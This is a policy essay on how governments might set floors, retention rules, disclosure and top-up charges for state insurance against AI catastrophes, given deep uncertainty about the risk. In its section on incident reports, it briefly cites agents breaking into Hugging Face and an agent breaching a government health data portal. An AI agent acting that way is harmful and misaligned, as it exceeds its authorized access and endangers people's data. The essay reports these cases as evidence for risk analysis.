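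One government might charge $50 million a year for AI cover that another thinks is worth $500 million. The first could be subsidizing its developer by $450 million a year, or it could sincerely put the risk at 0.05%, and its rivals couldn't tell which from the price. In the cotton case, the WTO panel treated American fees as suspiciously low partly because the OECD minimums were about double, but with AI even a tenfold gap would be weak evidence of a subsidy.

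The true risk would become clear only slowly. Five developers would have a 61% chance of operating for ten years without a catastrophe if the risk were 1% a year for each, and a 99.5% chance if it were 0.01%. After ten years without a catastrophe, someone who had initially thought the three rows of the table equally likely would still give the 1% row a 24% chance, and would lower the break-even premium only from $370 million to about $280 million. Ruling out a 1% risk with 95% confidence would take about 300 developer-years without a catastrophe, or six decades with five developers. That calculation assumes a constant risk, although the systems change every few months.

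Governments could avoid this problem by negotiating a minimum price without agreeing on a probability, much as the Participants did with the original export minimums. If an AI table set the minimum at $100 million for a given class, a government that charged $50 million would break the rule whatever it believed about the risk.

This would make open undercutting easy to identify, but members would argue about the grades instead. They also would not know whether their common price was high enough. If they chose $100 million and the true risk was 1%, each government that charged the minimum would be providing an internationally approved subsidy of $900 million a year. If they chose $10 million to satisfy the most optimistic member, the floor would constrain only governments that wanted to charge almost nothing. For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, $10 million is 0.02% of a year's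 sales.

### What audits, evaluations and incident reports could supply

Better evidence might narrow the range. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* says the core difficulty in insuring AI is the lack of historical data, so insurers and governments need substitutes for a loss record.

Auditors can check whether a developer does what it claims, such as restricting access to its models or keeping the ability to shut down a runaway agent. Their findings would help members rank developers and decide who deserves a discount, but wouldn't show how much each control lowers the chance of a $100 billion loss.

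The United States may eventually have official auditors of this kind. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, a draft bill that Anthropic pitched would have independent evaluators register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess developers and their models. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. If developers could also choose their evaluators, they would have some reason to pick lenient ones, a familiar problem with credit ratings. The evaluators would have to report an imminent risk of certain disasters within 72 hours. These warnings would be useful, but they wouldn't provide a yearly probability that could be used to calculate a premium.

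Insurers already price many AI policies by simulating how often a system makes errors, Hindustan Times reports. That works for common mistakes. A catastrophe happens only if the model is capable of the harm, something triggers it, the safeguards fail, and the damage then becomes enormous. An evaluation of the model's behavior usually measures only one of these conditions.

If experts could be wrong about each of these four links by a factor of three in either direction, and their errors were independent, their estimate for the whole chain would typically be uncertain by a factor of nine in either direction, an 81-fold range. Measuring one link perfectly would narrow this only to about 45-fold. Governments could help measure some links. Trout and colleagues note that no private evaluator could produce some of the evidence on how much models help people make weapons or mount cyberattacks, though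 insurers would use it directly to set prices.

Incident reports would add data on actual losses and near misses. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* describes two recent cases involving OpenAI's models: nearly 700 agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an agent breached an Australian government health data portal. Regular reporting would show how often such incidents happen and whether some developers have more of them than others.

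But the reports would mostly concern small losses. Suppose they showed ten incidents a year that cost more than $10 million. A loss above $10 billion should then happen once a century if losses a thousand times as large are a thousand times as rare, but once in 3,200 years if they are about 32,000 times as rare. Ten incidents are too few to tell these patterns apart. A decade of reports might be enough, if the worst disasters follow the same pattern as the small ones, which they may not.

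Market prices could also help if developers issued catastrophe bonds. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes a version in which a separate company holds the investors' money as collateral and the developer pays the investors a yearly coupon, which works like a premium. Suppose a bond covers losses from $9 billion to $10 billion and pays five percentage points more than a safe investment. The investors presumably think they have less than a 5% chance each year of losing their money, and losses can't be more likely to reach the state's layer above theirs. This gives the government an upper limit on the risk, but the bond doesn't provide the lower limit that a minimum premium needs.

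Members could learn which of two developers is riskier long before they learned what either should pay. Evidence of relative risk would therefore support common discounts and surcharges better than it would support a common price.

### A floor without the United States or China

An agreement among the EU, the United Kingdom, Japan and Korea would leave out most of the leading developers, like an aircraft agreement without the governments that support Airbus and Boeing. It might stop its members from undercutting each other to attract smaller developers. But the members would soon want permission to match American or Chinese terms, and matching would remove the price floor in the cases where competition was strongest.

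If the United States joined a minimum premium agreement and China didn't, the United States would have to either match China's terms or risk being undercut, as Participants already do in export credit. China's terms would be even harder to verify than those of an export loan, because a state bank or state shareholder can support a developer without selling it any cover.

The US and China now have a place to discuss AI. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, they set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. They also agreed on a channel for communicating about incidents, though the White House didn't define an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

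Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out the dialogue's aims before the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists them as preventing misunderstandings, sharing good practice in testing advanced models, keeping human judgement in control and warning each other of serious incidents. Afterwards Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

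No written statement from the talks includes that understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The Chinese account promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. None of these reports mentions insurance, liability or state guarantees. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

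The dialogue could still lead to incident reporting and shared testing methods, which a price floor would need. Paul Triolo, a China specialist interviewed by VOA, thinks each government must require its own companies to report serious incidents before the two can agree on when to notify each other. Shared testing methods would make it easier to compare American and Chinese systems.

An agreement on price looks much further away. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to Stan. Trump told the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. A minimum premium is a limited commitment, but it would still restrict how each government could support its own developers. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thinks even September's modest results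 may be close to the most the relationship allows.

An agreement between the two countries alone would cover most of the leading developers. Because the two governments would deal with each other every year, each could punish a cut in the other's premium by cutting its own. But each would need to see the other's terms, and disagreements about disclosure were one reason the earlier talks with China on export credit failed.

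### The gap in trade law

WTO law gives the export credit minimums some support but would do little for an AI floor. The ASCM covers subsidies to goods. A developer that sells access to a model over the internet is mainly selling a service, which falls under a separate treaty, the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). Article XV of the GATS recognises that subsidies can distort trade in services and commits members to negotiate rules on them, but members haven't agreed on any since the treaty took effect in 1995. A government harmed by another's subsidy can request consultations, and the other must give the request "sympathetic consideration".

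Under the GATS, a country that has promised to treat foreign suppliers of a service as well as its own might break that promise by offering a backstop only to domestic developers. But many countries excluded subsidies from these commitments. The promise also covers only discrimination, so a government could offer the same underpriced cover to every developer in its market without breaking it.

The ASCM could matter for robots, cars and other goods with AI built in. Even then, its ban on export subsidies wouldn't normally apply, because a general backstop isn't conditional on exporting. A rival country would have to show that the cover benefited particular companies and harmed its own industry. To prove a benefit, it would need a fair price for comparison, which would be hard to establish given the hundredfold disagreement.

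EU law reaches further. State aid rules cover services, so the Commission could stop a member state from undercharging its developer for a backstop, as it did with the bank guarantees. The Foreign Subsidies Regulation, which has applied since 2023, also lets the Commission act when a foreign government's support distorts competition inside the EU. It lists unlimited guarantees among the subsidies most likely to do this, so an American or Chinese promise to cover all of a developer's losses could lead the Commission to act against that developer. A limited backstop with a low premium would be harder to challenge, again because the Commission would need to know the right premium.

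### Charging the minimum and rescuing the developer anyway

A government can obey a price floor and still promise more than it charges for. Suppose it sells the $90 billion layer in the earlier example for the full $280 million, but investors think there is a 50% chance that it would also cover losses above the layer after a $200 billion loss. That expected rescue is worth $100 million a year to a developer with enough assets to lose, and the developer pays no premium for it.

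A price floor could even worsen the problem of implicit guarantees. A government that might otherwise have sold explicit cover at a discount, which taxpayers would at least know about, could instead sell nothing and let investors assume that it would help. The developer would then pay nothing for the backing.

Members could promise that a developer's shareholders will lose everything, and its lenders will take losses, before public money arrives. Trout is probably right that a broader promise never to rescue a developer wouldn't be credible, but a government can pay victims without saving the developer's owners. If shareholders and lenders lose first, an expected payment to victims does little to make the developer's capital cheaper. The EU adopted this principle for banks after the financial crisis by requiring shareholders and many creditors to absorb losses before most kinds of public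 support. A government might break the rule for a developer it considered vital, but at least the other members would see it happen.

### Rules that don't need a probability

The premium is only one of the terms on which governments could compete. Several others are easier to check.

| Rule | Must members agree on the risk? | Easiest way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum premium | Yes, at least on grades | Grade the developer generously |
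| Minimum retention | No | Rescue the developer after a loss |
| Ceiling on state cover | No | Pay more after a disaster |
| Common safety conditions | Only roughly | Check compliance leniently |
| Disclosure of terms | No | Leave the promise unwritten |

A minimum retention rule would require developers and their private insurers to bear the first part of any loss, perhaps $10 billion, before a state could pay. If a government started paying at $5 billion instead, anyone who read the law could see the breach. Developers would also still have a direct reason to prevent smaller disasters.

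Developers could buy far less than $10 billion of insurance today, so the rule would have to start with a lower amount, or count their own capital and any catastrophe bonds toward the requirement. AI Frontiers suggests that regulators could require a minimum amount of bond cover as a condition of a developer's licence.

Shipping offers a precedent for enforcing this against outsiders. Under the international convention on oil pollution, a tanker carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of oil must have insurance, and member states must enforce this on any such ship entering their ports, wherever it is registered. The required amount depends on the ship's size, so officials needn't estimate its chance of sinking. Governments could similarly require proof of cover from any developer that sold powerful models in their markets. Blocking an uninsured model would be harder than turning away a tanker, especially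 if anyone could download it.

**A ceiling on state cover** would stop governments from competing by promising to cover more losses. But the ceiling is least believable just after a disaster, when voters want the state to pay. If it also capped the developer's liability, victims would bear the losses above the cap.

Under **common safety conditions**, governments would sell cover only to developers that met agreed standards. The Geneva Association (2026), an insurance industry research body, similarly recommends that governments use public schemes for natural disasters where private capacity is missing, and design them to strengthen incentives to reduce risk.

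Insurers could help to write the conditions. American legislators base much of their fire and building law on codes from private bodies, and fire insurance underwriters founded the most important of these bodies in 1896, as CSIS notes. The conditions would lower the risk directly, whereas a premium does so only if the developer responds to it. The conditions would need frequent updates, and a government could inspect its own developer carelessly. But an inspector from another country can more easily check whether a shutdown procedure works than whether the risk is 0.05%.

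**Disclosure** would require each government to publish the premium, the layer of losses covered, any liability cap and the probability it assumed. This is the easiest rule to adopt, and it would partly test whether governments price risk honestly. A government that put its own developer's risk at 0.01% and a similar foreign developer's at 1% would have to explain the difference. Bessent already calls some Chinese models "dangerous", according to AsiaOne. If an American premium assumed almost no danger from comparable American models, the US government would have to explain why, though better safeguards might be the reason.

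A minimum retention combined with disclosure looks like the most practical start. Members could check both without agreeing on the probability of a catastrophe, and the retention would protect taxpayers even if the premium for cover above it was wrong. Safety conditions could follow once members trusted each other's inspections.

### A top-up charge on underpriced cover

The global minimum tax suggests another way to deal with governments outside an agreement. Large multinational companies are supposed to pay at least 15% tax on their profits in each country. If one country charges 9%, the parent company's home country can collect the other 6%. If it doesn't, other countries where the group operates can. The low-tax country then loses revenue without giving the company much of an advantage.

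If the agreed minimum premium for an AI developer were $100 million and its government charged $40 million, members in whose markets the developer sells could impose charges totaling the missing $60 million. The money could perhaps go into a fund to compensate victims in their own countries. The developer's government would gain nothing by undercutting the minimum, even if it had never joined the agreement.

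But the tax is based on a company's audited profits, while the AI charge would be based on a disputed estimate of risk. If the developer's government honestly thought $40 million was enough, it would see the charge as a tariff.

The tax has also met resistance from the United States, the country that matters most here. In 2025 Congress considered retaliatory taxes against countries that applied such charges to American companies, but dropped them after the G7 agreed to an exemption. The wider group of countries behind the tax adopted the exemption in January 2026. Groups with American parents are now exempt from both top-up charges, though other countries can still apply their own domestic minimum taxes to profits earned on their territory. The United States would probably resist a charge on its AI developers at least as strongly.

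A rule requiring proof of cover at the border would be easier to defend, because it would apply to domestic and foreign developers alike and no one would have to accuse a government of giving a subsidy.

### Could a floor do harm?

A floor set far too high would reduce cover. If the true risk is 0.01% and the members assume 1%, a developer would have to pay $1 billion a year for cover worth $10 million. Unless the law required it to buy, it would refuse, leaving the victims of any disaster with less money to claim. Private cover might shrink too. Trout and colleagues credit the American nuclear backstop with giving private insurers the confidence to enter the market, and a state layer that developers couldn't afford would not have that effect.

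CSIS adds that for many businesses, an activity they can't insure is effectively forbidden. This is a serious concern for a hospital or a bank that wants to use AI. It applies less to the largest developers, which have kept building models with almost no catastrophe cover. A high floor on voluntary cover would therefore leave most of them with as little cover as they have now. If cover were compulsory, the overcharge would work as a tax, and members could limit the damage by starting with a low rate and raising it as evidence accumulated. But governments tend to find it easier to lower a charge than to raise one, as the history of the export minimums since 2010 also suggests.

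Large developers might also welcome a floor because it would hurt their smaller rivals. A fixed charge of $100 million is 0.2% of revenue for a company with sales of $50 billion, but 20% for one with sales of $500 million. Members could avoid much of this harm by exempting less capable systems and requiring less cover from developers with fewer users.

Some small developers would still have to pay a lot. A company with 50 employees could release a model that helps people make a pathogen, and the company's small size wouldn't reduce the harm from a pandemic. Charging it less than a large company for the same danger would subsidise the developer least able to compensate victims. The more reasonable fear is that large developers would help write the grading rules and choose tests that suited their own systems. Publishing the tests and letting researchers with no ties to any developer propose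 changes would make that harder.
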